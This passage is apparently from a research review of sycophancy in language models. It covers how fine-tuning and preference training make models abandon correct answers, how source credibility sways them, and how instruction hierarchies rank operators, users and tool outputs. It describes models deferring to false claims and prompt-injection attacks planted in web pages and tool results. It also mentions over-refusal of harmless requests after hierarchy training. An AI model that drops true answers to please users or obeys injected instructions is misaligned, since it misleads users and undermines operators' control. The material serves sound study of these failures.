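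Huang and Cai also found that post-training can have a large effect even when the average barely changes, because it alters which questions a model gives way on. In the peanut story, an opposing opinion raised the chance of switching from 12% to 94% for Hermes 3 but only from 49% to 60% for Meta's own version of Llama, though both were built on the same base model.

To measure this across all the stories, the researchers predicted each released model's pattern from earlier checkpoints, after accounting for how those checkpoints answered without pressure. For six released models, using the checkpoint saved after preference optimisation removed 85–98% of the remaining error in predicting responses to a stated opinion. Using the base model removed at most 15%, and using the best model trained by another route from the same base, at most 44%. Someone testing a released model therefore can't rely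 on a list of weak points from a related one.

### Supervised fine-tuning or preference training

When Gupta and colleagues tested OLMo 2 after each stage of post-training, the share of correct answers lost to misleading cues rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, and it continued to rise at each later stage. In Yao and colleagues' test, Tülu 3 changed its answer when asked "Are you sure?" most often right after supervised fine-tuning and less often after preference training with DPO. Training on example answers was enough to produce deference in both models, while the effect of preference training depended on the recipe.

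Yang and colleagues compared the training stages of three openly documented recipes, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, on three benchmarks. The first challenges correct answers to mathematical and medical questions with increasingly elaborate rebuttals, the second uses Perez and colleagues' opinion questions, and the third measures how readily a model validates users and avoids direct guidance when giving personal advice. In all nine comparisons, the score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of them, by an average of only 4.2 percentage points.

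Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect in one of the same models. They used 1,000 MMLU questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways that didn't suggest a different one, from "Are you sure?" to claims that a textbook disagreed. OLMo 3 changed 12.5% of its answers after supervised fine-tuning and 31.6% after DPO. Later reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks left the rate about the same.

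The two groups tested the same stages of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, so their results can be compared. The first two rows come from Blank and colleagues, who did not test base models, and the rest come from Yang and colleagues. "Preference" means the checkpoint after DPO.

| Test | OLMo 3 base | OLMo 3 SFT | OLMo 3 preference | Tülu 3 base | Tülu 3 SFT | Tülu 3 preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge naming no alternative | – | 12.5% | 31.6% | – | 11.4% | 7.0% |
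| Challenge naming a wrong option | – | 97.5% | 96.7% | – | 71.4% | 61.2% |
| Escalating rebuttals | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Siding with the user's opinions | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Validation and indirectness in advice | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Much of the apparent contradiction comes from differences in how the user challenged the model. When the user named a wrong option, OLMo 3 already gave way almost every time after supervised fine-tuning, which left little room for preference training to make it worse, so an increase could show up only under milder challenges. Yang and colleagues' rebuttals went on to offer justifications and citations, which probably made them more like the stronger challenge. The training recipe also matters. Under every kind of challenge in the table, preference training made Tülu 3 less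 likely to give way, but it also made the model more likely to side with a user's opinions.

The 92% figure also understates the effect of preference training in some cases. A model that ignored the user would score about 50% on the opinion questions. Measured from that baseline, supervised fine-tuning accounts for 83% of Tülu 3's tendency to side with the user after DPO. In OLMo 3, most of the later increase came from reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, which added 11.7 points, compared with 2.2 from DPO.

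The base models in these recipes already sided with the user more than 70% of the time, which is closer to Perez and colleagues' finding than to nostalgebraist's. The base models' high rates under escalating rebuttals are harder to interpret, because these models often produced malformed replies and the test had no neutral message to show how often they would have dropped a correct answer without a rebuttal.

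Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data by identifying a pattern of internal activity associated with siding with users and measuring how strongly different examples produced it. On average, supervised fine-tuning and preference examples scored about the same in two of the three recipes, while preference examples scored somewhat higher in OLMo 3. But the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many examples during supervised fine-tuning, so the researchers concluded that this stage exposed them to more sycophancy.

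Counting examples may understate the effect of preference training, however, because DPO learns from the difference between two answers. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 only to imitate the preferred answers, it changed its answer 21.3% of the time under the milder challenges, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six related methods that also contrast better and worse answers had effects about as large as DPO's or larger.

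### Who wrote and judged the preference pairs

The preference data for OLMo 3 contained almost no examples of the behaviour that training on it produced. Only 4% of the examples had more than one exchange, and a user corrected the model on a matter of fact in just 11. As rated by an AI judge, the preferred answers agreed with users slightly less often than the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was preferred just 10.6% of the time. The behaviour therefore does not seem to come from a bias towards false agreement in the labels, which Shapira and colleagues proved that training can amplify.

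Blank and colleagues traced most of the increase to the models that had written the answers. In about half the data, a large model called Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. If one model always writes the winner and another always writes the loser, the DPO reward that best explains the labels is

reward = log(probability under the preferred writer / probability under the rejected writer)

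Training therefore encourages anything that the preferred model does more often than the rejected one. Qwen3-32B, the preferred model, abandoned correct answers 13.6% of the time, about 22 times the 0.6% rate of Qwen3-0.6B. The implied reward for abandoning a correct answer is the natural log of that ratio, about 3.1. The trained model can learn this behavior without seeing examples of it, if the two models' ordinary answers contain enough signs of the same difference.

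The researchers tested this by training 15 versions of OLMo 3 on answers from different pairs of writers. The log-ratio of the two writers' rates of giving way accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. The model trained on the original pair gave way more than a third of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels, making the small model's answers the preferred ones, it gave way 0.6% of the time. But accuracy on the full set of questions also fell from 56% to 39%, largely because the model often failed to give a clear answer.

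The sycophancy of the models that wrote the answers is probably not the only cause, because larger models also differ from smaller ones in other ways. Qwen3-14B gave way slightly less often than Qwen3-4B, at 5.3% compared with 6.7%, yet preferring the 14B model's answers raised OLMo 3's rate to 24.5%, while preferring the 4B model's answers lowered it to 6.6%. With the two OLMo 2 models, the smaller one gave way more often, and preferring its answers did produce the higher rate, 17.9% compared with 11.9%.

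For most of the other half of OLMo 3's preference data, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 open models. Training on this part alone produced a smaller increase, to 21.1%. Tülu 3's developers also used a GPT judge and a varied pool of models, which may be why DPO did not make that model more likely to give way. Blank and colleagues tested this by keeping Tülu 3's prompts and fine-tuned starting model but replacing the answers with those of the two Qwen models, which raised the rate after DPO from 7.0% to 27.0%.

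These experiments show that preference optimisation can create or reduce deference depending on where the answers come from. They don't test the effect of human judgment, because models wrote the answers in both recipes, and either a model or a fixed rule decided which was better. The supervised fine-tuning results have a related limitation. Yang and colleagues note that much of the data came from leading models that had already gone through preference training, so a model could acquire sycophancy by imitating answers that human preferences had shaped.

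Sharma and colleagues provide more direct evidence about human labels. They followed a 52-billion-parameter model that Perez and colleagues had studied, as it underwent reinforcement learning against a reward model trained partly on Anthropic's human comparisons. The model became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's feelings about a text and to accept a user's wrong answer, but how often it repeated a user's mistakes showed no clear trend. None of these researchers trained the same model on the same pairs of answers twice, once with human labels and once with a model's labels. Doing so would separate the effect of human judgment from that of the optimisation method.

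## Whether models follow the evidence or the person

If a model treats a false claim as evidence, the claim should sway it more when the source seems reliable. If the model defers to users, the claim should sway it more when the user is the one making it. If the model is trying to please a judge, its answer should depend on who will see the answer and what they reward. BASIL only compared claims from users with claims from third parties. Several experiments in 2026 also varied how reliable the source seemed, and one of them varied the audience.

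### One false claim, many sources

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) attributed the same false claims to different sources. They tested two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. To make the error believable, they chose the wrong option that another model, Llama 3.3 70B, rated most plausible.

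The endorsement came from the user ("I believe the answer is..."), a friend, a professor, a textbook, several experts who agreed, or a lookup tool the model called. Sources that seemed credible changed the models' answers far more often than the user's belief did, and the user's belief changed them somewhat more often than a friend's. Results were similar when the claim came as a challenge after the model had answered.

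Models can therefore abandon a correct answer even when the user hasn't given an opinion. The user's opinion sways them slightly more than a friend's, which could reflect deference to the user. But it could also be because a user who reports that a friend chose C hasn't said they agree, and may be asking because they doubt it.

In another test, the prompt described the source only by how often it had been correct: 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Models followed the source more often as its stated accuracy rose. Deference to people can't explain this, because the source was anonymous and only its record changed. But the result doesn't show that models gave each record the right weight, and the researchers don't assume that models follow Bayes' rule.

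In another test, the user and a second source each endorsed a different wrong answer, and each question was repeated with the answers swapped. When models changed their answer, they usually sided with the more trustworthy source, often by a large margin. This rules out the possibility that models always put the user first, at least on factual questions where the user offers only a belief.

Models respond to how reliable a source appears in the prompt, which can be quite different from how reliable it is. A user's report that a tool had returned an answer influenced most models nearly as much as the tool's actual output did. A user could therefore win a model's agreement more easily by inventing a lookup result than by stating an opinion.

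Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, found a similar weakness when a note attributed a wrong answer to "the verified source". Seven of eight models abandoned between 45% and 88% of their correct answers to trivia questions after seeing the note. It usually had a larger effect than a user's claim to be a domain expert who was "pretty sure". The exception, Gemini 3.1 Pro, resisted both. In the five open models, a hedged suggestion had the least effect and the claim of verification the most, although the prompt contained no evidence of verification.

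### Experts, friends and other models

Professors and textbooks differ from friends in expertise, but a model might also trust people more than machines. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) compared the influence of human experts, friends and other language models. It tested Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 on 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three sets. Before answering, the model read that one, three, five or nine others had all given the same answer. The group's answer was right or wrong at random, so across the experiment it carried no information.

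The table shows how often models gave the wrong answer when a group of nine endorsed it, alongside their usual error rates.

| Questions | Nine experts wrong | Nine language models wrong | Usual error rate, range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% | 10–12% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% | 4–11% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% | 13–38% |

Since each question had only two possible answers, the first two columns include mistakes the models would have made anyway. On reading comprehension, nine language models caused only a few extra errors, while nine experts roughly tripled the usual error rate. The effects of nine friends and nine language models were within 2 percentage points of each other on every set.

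Bajaj and Tiganj then showed models conflicting answers from one person and one other language model. The models changed their original answer in only 4–13% of cases. When the person was an expert, 91% of the changes on reading comprehension were to the person's answer, as were 95% on reasoning and 81% on moral judgment. When the person was a friend, the figures were 40%, 38% and 28%, so the models more often switched to the other language model's answer.

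These results are evidence against a general tendency to defer to humans. Friends had no advantage from being human, but the word "expert" had a large effect. The experiment didn't include any machines described as experts, such as a model specialising in law, so it can't show whether the label would help a machine as much as it helped a person.

The experiment also does not show that models trust experts too much. On the reading questions, nine mistaken experts shifted Llama's log-odds towards their answer by 8.0, compared with 3.7 for nine language models and 2.3 for nine friends. Nine experts who were each right 71% of the time and made independent mistakes would justify a shift of about 8.0. The experts' answers were random in this experiment, but a model processing one prompt at a time could not detect this.

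### Rank within a profession

Models also distinguish between levels of expertise. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested 11 models on mathematics, law and medicine, with endorsements from people of four ranks in each field. Both right and wrong endorsements generally had larger effects as rank increased. On one set of medical questions, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered 54.3% correctly without an endorsement. A board-certified physician's endorsement raised accuracy by 38.1 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 35.6 when it was wrong. A wrong endorsement from a first-year student lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points.

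A model that defers to physicians should show this near-symmetry, since it has no way to distinguish wrong endorsements from right ones in advance. But Qwen2.5 14B did not follow the pattern on the mathematics questions. It became 11 to 19 points more accurate when somebody endorsed a wrong answer, which suggests that the extra sentence also affected how well the model handled the format. Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are just as susceptible as others, but they took each model's answer directly from the probabilities of the answer letters, so the reasoning models could not reason before answering.

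Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, studied the internal activity of three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. When the prompt included a physician's endorsement of a wrong answer, accuracy on medical questions the models had previously answered correctly fell to 15% for Llama, 29% for Qwen and 34% for Gemma. The researchers trained classifiers to read the correct answer from a model's internal activity on the plain question, then applied them to the prompt with the endorsement. On questions where Gemma switched to the physician's wrong answer, the classifiers' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% in the later layers, compared with 25% for guessing.

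One of their own examples suggests that the model kept the relevant knowledge, although they describe the effect as erasure. Asked about a patient with untreated diabetes, Gemma correctly reasoned that the patient's urine would be low in bicarbonate, then chose the physician's option, which listed bicarbonate as high. The knowledge was still there but no longer determined the answer. A classifier score far below chance also fits this account, because it means that the activity now points to the physician's answer. If the model had weighed the physician's word against its own reasoning, it should at least have noted that they conflicted.

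The position of a claim also affects deference, although position is not evidence. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that moving an authority's claim from before the question to after it increased deference in all five models tested, by up to 9.9 percentage points. Several authorities had more influence than one, which is appropriate if they are independent. Models therefore respond to reliability but don't weigh it consistently.

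### Users who say they are experts

An earlier experiment seemed to show that a user's claimed expertise hardly matters. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a user endorse a wrong answer to questions from MMLU, an easier test related to MMLU-Pro. Seven models, each with about 7 billion parameters, agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. When users introduced themselves as beginners, intermediates or advanced experts in a subject, the agreement rate changed by less than 5 percentage points in six of the seven models. The researchers concluded that models respond to the presence of an opinion and do not represent the user's expertise.

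Joswin and colleagues suggest three reasons why their results differed so much from those of Wang and colleagues. Their medical experiment used recognised professional titles, while Wang and colleagues mostly described competence, such as the ability to work independently on common tasks. In Wang and colleagues' study, the claimed expertise was also often unrelated to the question, and the users were vouching for themselves, which anyone can do.

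A 2025 extended version of *When Truth Is Overridden* helps separate these explanations because it gives results for the same descriptions in the third person. The table shows how often two of the models agreed with the wrong answer.

| Model and speaker | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, user | 43.0% | 38.5% | 39.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, someone else | 23.5% | 31.6% | 34.1% |
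| Llama 3.1 8B, user | 48.7% | 47.5% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, someone else | 23.9% | 37.6% | 35.3% |

When the speaker was someone other than the user, agreement was 6 to 11 points higher for advanced experts than for beginners in all four instruction-tuned models, but not in two of the other three models. The same kinds of description worked for these third parties, so weak descriptions and mismatched subjects can't fully explain why users' expertise had so little effect. The models evidently could represent expertise but made little use of it when the expert was the user.

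Qwen and Llama agreed slightly more often with users who admitted to knowing little than with self-described experts. Caution about users who may be lying about their expertise doesn't justify this, because people rarely pretend to be beginners, and a model that weighed testimony sensibly would discount what a self-described beginner said. When the speaker was the user rather than someone else, agreement with a beginner rose by about 20 points for Qwen and 25 for Llama, compared with 5 and 10 for an advanced expert. This is good evidence that the models deferred to users as such, even though they were also sensitive to other people's expertise.

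However, the evidence comes from small models released by 2024, and an advanced user still influenced them more than an advanced third party did. In the newer models that Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested, professors and textbooks had far more influence than users. The prompts also differed, so the comparison doesn't prove that developers have reduced deference to users, but it suggests that results from these older models are a poor guide to current ones.

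### When the user can't see the answer

The user also reads the answer, so a model might agree to avoid disappointing them. To test this, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told their four models who would see the response. In one version, the user would see it and could reply. In the other, only an independent grader would see it, and the user could never find out what it said. In both versions, they told the models that only factual correctness would affect the score.

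The user's false belief moved the models' answers by about the same amount whether or not the user would see those answers. Models that ignored the information about the audience would have produced the same result, so the researchers checked whether the models had understood it. They asked the models who would receive the response and added a side task in which the best choice sometimes depended on the audience. In one version of the task, a choice called RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while SAFE always earned 0.4 points. The checks confirmed that the models understood who the audience was and could act on that information.

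The result is strong evidence against the idea that these models know the right answer and hide it only while the user is watching. It is weaker evidence about whether they try to satisfy their grader, because both versions told the models that only correctness would be scored. A model that cared only about its score should have given the answer it thought most likely to be right in both cases. Models that kept adopting the user's answer were either persuaded by it or acting from habit.

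The habit could still have come from preference training. If training rewarded agreement whenever somebody stated a belief, a model might agree with stated beliefs in general, even when the grader rewards the truth. Testing whether models follow the grader would require changing what the grader rewards, as Højmark and colleagues did with invented documents about o3's grader. Nobody has combined the two designs by telling a model that a private grader prefers agreement with the user.

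### Agreement when the user offers no evidence

Multiple-choice tests record which answer a model picks, but a model can also yield to a user by softening its language. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measured this in ordinary prose. They wrote 349 claims about the world, such as one about whether daily social media use makes teenagers more anxious. For each claim, language models generated 32 prompts in the voices of users whose views ranged from sceptical to convinced.

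Two AI judges read each prompt and each response separately. They estimated what a person who wrote it would pay for a bet worth $1 if the claim were true. A price of 80 cents corresponds to 80% confidence. For each claim, the researchers then fitted a line to the results:

log-odds of the response's confidence = a + b × log-odds of the user's confidence

The constant a measures how strongly the model supports the claim regardless of the user, and b measures how much its support changes with the user's. The Pander Score is the average of b across claims, multiplied by 100. Suppose a model's response conveys 30% confidence in a claim when the user is 20% confident. If the user were 80% confident instead, the response would convey 31% confidence with a score of 1, 48% with a score of 28, and 75% with a score of 70.

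A model should change its view if the user supplies new evidence, so Botas and colleagues tried to keep it out of their prompts. They chose claims on which users were unlikely to know anything the model didn't, told the prompt writers to avoid new evidence, and discarded any prompt in which either of two judges found some. A stranger's opinion can itself be slight evidence, so the ideal score may not be exactly zero, but it should be close on well-studied questions like these.

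They tested 18 models, using some prompts in which the user discussed the claim and others in which the user assigned a task that assumed it. They kept the instructions only when both judges were at least 90% sure that the truth of the claim mattered. These are the scores for six flagship models in August 2026:

| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
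| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

Claude Fable 5's score in conversation was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so training a model to be helpful does not inevitably make it follow the user's opinion. GLM-5.2's score is hard to explain as a response to evidence, because the researchers removed nearly everything that could count as evidence except the opinion itself.

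All 18 models scored higher under instructions. In one example, the user asked for a sign containing an exaggerated health statistic. Grok 4.6 repeated the number, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a corrected one. Asking for a sign instead of an opinion presumably doesn't make a user better informed, so the models probably didn't score higher because they judged the user more reliable. More likely, they treat the assumptions in a request as part of the task. That is closer to obeying the user's wishes than to believing the user's claims, though the effect on the reader may be the same.

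The rankings are more trustworthy than the exact scores. Replacing the judges didn't reverse any statistically significant ranking, but one of the two original judges gave instructional scores 6 to 34 points higher than the other. Every model also scored 8 to 22 points higher in conversation on prompts written by GPT-5.4 mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash. A gap of a few points between two models therefore means little.

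A more basic limitation, which Botas and colleagues acknowledge, is that the prompts contain no new evidence, so a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score.

### Resisting users and ignoring sources

That limitation matters in practice. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad compared how often models adopted the user's answer with how often they adopted one from a source described as reliable. This time, the model had initially got half the questions wrong, and on these the user or source gave the correct answer.

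Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the reliable source's 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Opus 5 looks much better in how it treats users, but it barely distinguished between a user's guess and a textbook. Sonnet 5 distinguished between them more clearly, but it was far too easily swayed by both. An ideal model would respond to users roughly as Opus 5 does and to good sources roughly as Sonnet 5 does.

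The contrast might only mean that Opus 5 is less willing to change its answers, whoever objects. The researchers therefore also tried to make individual models less sycophantic. In one prompt, they told the model to treat the user's claims as hypotheses and not to change its answer merely because the user objected. Although the prompt did not mention textbooks or experts, the models also became less willing to accept answers from them. Across these attempts, the fall in agreement with users correlated closely with the fall in agreement with reliable sources, at 0.87 for the four leading models and 0.90 for two open ones.

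To find out whether the two behaviours share machinery, the researchers removed parts of the open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They collected 512 cases in which each model had given in to a user, and defined the loss as minus the logarithm of the probability of that answer. Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss by approximately

−w × slope of the loss with respect to w

Removing a weight with a high average should make the model less likely to give in. From the model's billions of weights, the researchers excluded those that mattered most for ordinary answers, then set the 1,000 remaining weights with the highest averages to zero. None of the examples used to choose these weights contained a claim from an outside source.

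After pruning, Llama gave in to users on 37.5% of new questions with similar wording, down from 57.4%, and Qwen on 29.4%, down from 51.3%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect. The pruned models did about as well as before on tests of reading, knowledge and programming, and could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt. But they also became less responsive to reliable sources. The table shows how far a claim shifted the log-odds towards the answer it supported.

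| Model and claim | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, user gives a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 |
| Llama, reliable source gives a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 |
| Llama, reliable source gives the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 |
| Qwen, user gives a wrong answer | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Qwen, reliable source gives a wrong answer | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Qwen, reliable source gives the right answer | 24.86 | 18.72 |

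In Llama, the influence of a reliable source with the right answer fell by 53%, more than the 35% fall in the influence of a mistaken user. The result was better in Qwen, where the reliable source's influence fell by 25% and the mistaken user's by 42%. These results show that neither model handles users' claims with machinery entirely separate from what it uses for reliable sources. When the researchers chose weights using only claims from reliable sources, 39% of the weights chosen in Llama and 30% in Qwen were also in the original selection. For weights chosen for recalling facts, the overlap was 1% or less.

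The overlap is far from complete. Two selections of weights for the same behaviour, based on different examples of users' claims, overlapped by 85% and 70%, so some of the weights may be specific to users. Pruning also had no consistent effect on how warmly the models judged a user's work or how readily they validated a user's feelings. The argument that sycophancy is a misjudgement of evidence therefore applies to factual claims and may not extend to flattery.

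Kumar and Chopra found that the influence of a verified source can be partly separated from that of a user. In three open models, they identified the average pattern of change in internal activity caused by a claim from each. The two patterns were nearly parallel, with similarities of 0.90 to 0.99, where 1 means identical direction. Yet removing the source's pattern reduced agreement with wrong sources by 64 to 78 percentage points, while removing the user's pattern reduced it by at most 11.

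Removing the user's pattern reduced agreement with mistaken users by 42 points in Qwen3.5, 34 in OLMo 3.1 and 16 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. In OLMo 3.1, it left agreement with sources unchanged. A developer might be able to make a model less deferential to users without making it ignore everyone else. But all the claims in this test were false, so the test doesn't directly show whether the altered models would still accept a valid correction from a source.

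## Which people models obey when they conflict

A model can weigh a claim by how often its source is right, but with an instruction it also matters whether the speaker is entitled to give it. Suppose a bank uses a language model to answer its customers. The company that trained the model has set some limits, and the bank has told the model to discuss only the customer's own account. A customer asks for a neighbour's balance, then pastes in an invoice containing an instruction to approve a payment. Even if the customer is honest and well informed, they have no right to see the neighbour's balance.

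Anthropic calls a business in the bank's position an operator. OpenAI calls it a developer, but "operator" avoids confusion with the company that trained the model.

### What a preference label leaves out

A preference label doesn't rank the company, the operator (here a bank), the user (the bank's customer) and third parties such as the author of an invoice, so it gives no information about who comes first when all four want the same thing. Four parties can be ordered in 24 ways. A label that favours the bank's rule over the customer's request rules out half of these orders, and settling the whole order takes at least three such conflicts. Even then, a network that has learned to put the company above the bank and the bank above the customer may not put the company above the customer.

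A model can learn a ranking from conflicts only if the prompt marks who wrote which part. Otherwise the reward model will give the same words the same score whether they came from the bank or the customer. Raters must also know and apply the ranking, because a rater who simply prefers the more obliging answer will teach the model to ignore the bank. Raters who apply it are, in Coyne's terms, extending the company's judgment, so the ranking comes from the company's policy and not from the raters' approval.

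### Building the ranking into the examples

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) published the best-known method for getting models to rank instructions by source. They compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. Instructions planted on a web page, an attack called prompt injection, could redirect a model as easily as the operator's instructions could. The researchers proposed that the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions, should outrank the user's messages, which should outrank anything returned by a tool, such as search results.

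A model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits the purpose of the higher-ranked one. If an operator has set up a car sales assistant, the model should agree when a user asks it to speak Spanish, but not when a user asks it to sell a car for $1. Wallace and colleagues call the first kind of instruction aligned and the second misaligned, and they built training examples for each.

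For aligned instructions, the researchers had a language model write compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them into parts. They placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as though the whole request had come from the top level. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. In one example, the system message is a request for the main verbs in a text, and the text includes an instruction to become a greeting bot and output "Howdy, partner!" The correct answer is "are, output". The model learned to refuse when ignoring the lower-ranked instruction left no way to proceed.

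To prepare the model for hostile web pages, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write instructions that would mislead the first. They inserted these instructions into search results and kept as the target the answer the model should have given without them. Human approval did not determine whose instructions took priority in these examples, although the training combined supervised fine-tuning with RLHF.

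The trained model was 63% better at keeping its system message secret. It also became more than 30% more robust to jailbreaks, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data, so it had learned something broader than a list of known attacks. But it sometimes refused or ignored harmless requests. The researchers also trained it to ignore every instruction it found on a web page, though they acknowledged that some are harmless, such as a link labelled "Click here" for a basketball score.

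*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that no published method had gone beyond three or four levels of instruction priority or tested every pair of levels against each other. It trains a model on five levels, which make ten pairs. Ordinary DPO treats all violations equally, but this version weights them by seriousness and counts breaking a top-level rule as worse than breaking a bottom-level one. Preference optimisation can therefore teach a ranking if the training pairs are built to reflect it.

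In *Control Illusion* (2026), Geng, Li and colleagues tested six earlier models and found that they often failed to put the system message above the user's, even in simple conflicts about formatting. The models obeyed a constraint more reliably when the prompt tied it to a familiar kind of social standing, such as authority or expertise. The researchers suggest that models absorb these social rankings in pretraining, and that the rankings may influence behaviour more than the system-over-user ranking taught later.

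### What the published rules say

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by giving each one a level of authority (OpenAI, 2025).

| Level | Where the instructions come from | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec only | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in a message | Root |
| Developer | The operator, plus defaults in the Spec | Root and system |
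| User | The user, plus defaults in the Spec | Any level above; users can also change the defaults |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec | Users and operators, even by implication |
| No authority | Tool results, quoted text, the model's own earlier messages | Ignored as instructions unless a higher level gives them authority |

The Spec's ranking covers who may direct the model, not how reliable sources are, so a tool result can still be excellent evidence. If a web page contains a basketball score and an instruction to email the user's conversations to a stranger, the model should believe the score and ignore the instruction.

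Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should ignore an instruction if it conflicts with the wording or intent of a higher-level one, if a later message at the same level replaces it, or if the model suspects it is a mistake. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. Otherwise it should obey users and operators except in specific categories of harm. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that these exceptions are limited because OpenAI regards benefiting humanity as its own goal and doesn't want models to pursue it autonomously. If models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's idea of what is good for society, OpenAI would be deciding moral questions for everyone.

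OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new edition in October 2026, organised around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new edition with the previous one and found the chain of command essentially unchanged. The main addition on authority, according to Mowshowitz, is a section on human oversight, under which models must actively support attempts to oversee, correct or shut them down, and should report disagreements and any sign that oversight has been compromised.

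The new edition also rejects a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", which is what critics say RLHF produces, and warns against one that privately decides what someone really wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of their later view as a decision they have already made. Arthur, the agent in Christiano's *Approval directed agents*, acts on that kind of prediction, whereas OpenAI wants the model to use it to advise the person, who then decides.

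Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, Claude should give weight to instructions from Anthropic, operators and users, with trust generally decreasing in that order. The order isn't strict, and an operator who gives clearly harmful instructions loses trust. Operators can restrict what Claude does for users but can't turn it against users' basic interests. Claude should treat instructions in documents and search results as information rather than as commands.

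Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may refuse a seriously unethical request as a conscientious objector, even if the request comes from Anthropic, but it may not deceive or sabotage its overseers or resist a legitimate instruction to stop. If someone steals the model or bypasses Anthropic's official decision-making, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive, but still not resist shutdown. Mowshowitz thinks the approaches of OpenAI and Anthropic have, if anything, moved further apart, with OpenAI relying on rules and Anthropic on character.

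Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Reuters it was a constitution of sorts for future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The 37-page code is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the code puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the code, a model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

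The three documents differ most on refusal. OpenAI ties it mainly to listed categories of harm, Anthropic leaves more to Claude's ethical judgment, and Microsoft's draft requires a model to stop when the rules leave no permitted way to finish. All three forbid a model from preventing its own correction, even where they allow it to decline to act.

These documents are also statements of intent. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training, and OpenAI says its released models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Mowshowitz complains that several principles would support the same answer in many of the new Spec's examples, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

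### Superiors and subordinates

None of these documents tells a model to obey people because of their social rank. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) tested whether models do so anyway by having pairs of AI agents play people of unequal status, such as a principal and a teacher, or a bishop and a priest. It used 14 pairs of roles, with about ten pairs of detailed characters for each. Human judges saw a difference in status in 96.5% of the character pairs they checked.

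In one test, an agent tried to change the other's mind, starting from arguments in an existing collection of persuasive conversations. In another, an agent made a request that models are supposed to refuse. Some of these requests were dangerous and others merely improper, such as asking for a dirty joke. In each test, the higher-ranking agent spoke first in some runs and the lower-ranking agent in others. GPT-5 then judged whether the other agent had been persuaded or had complied.

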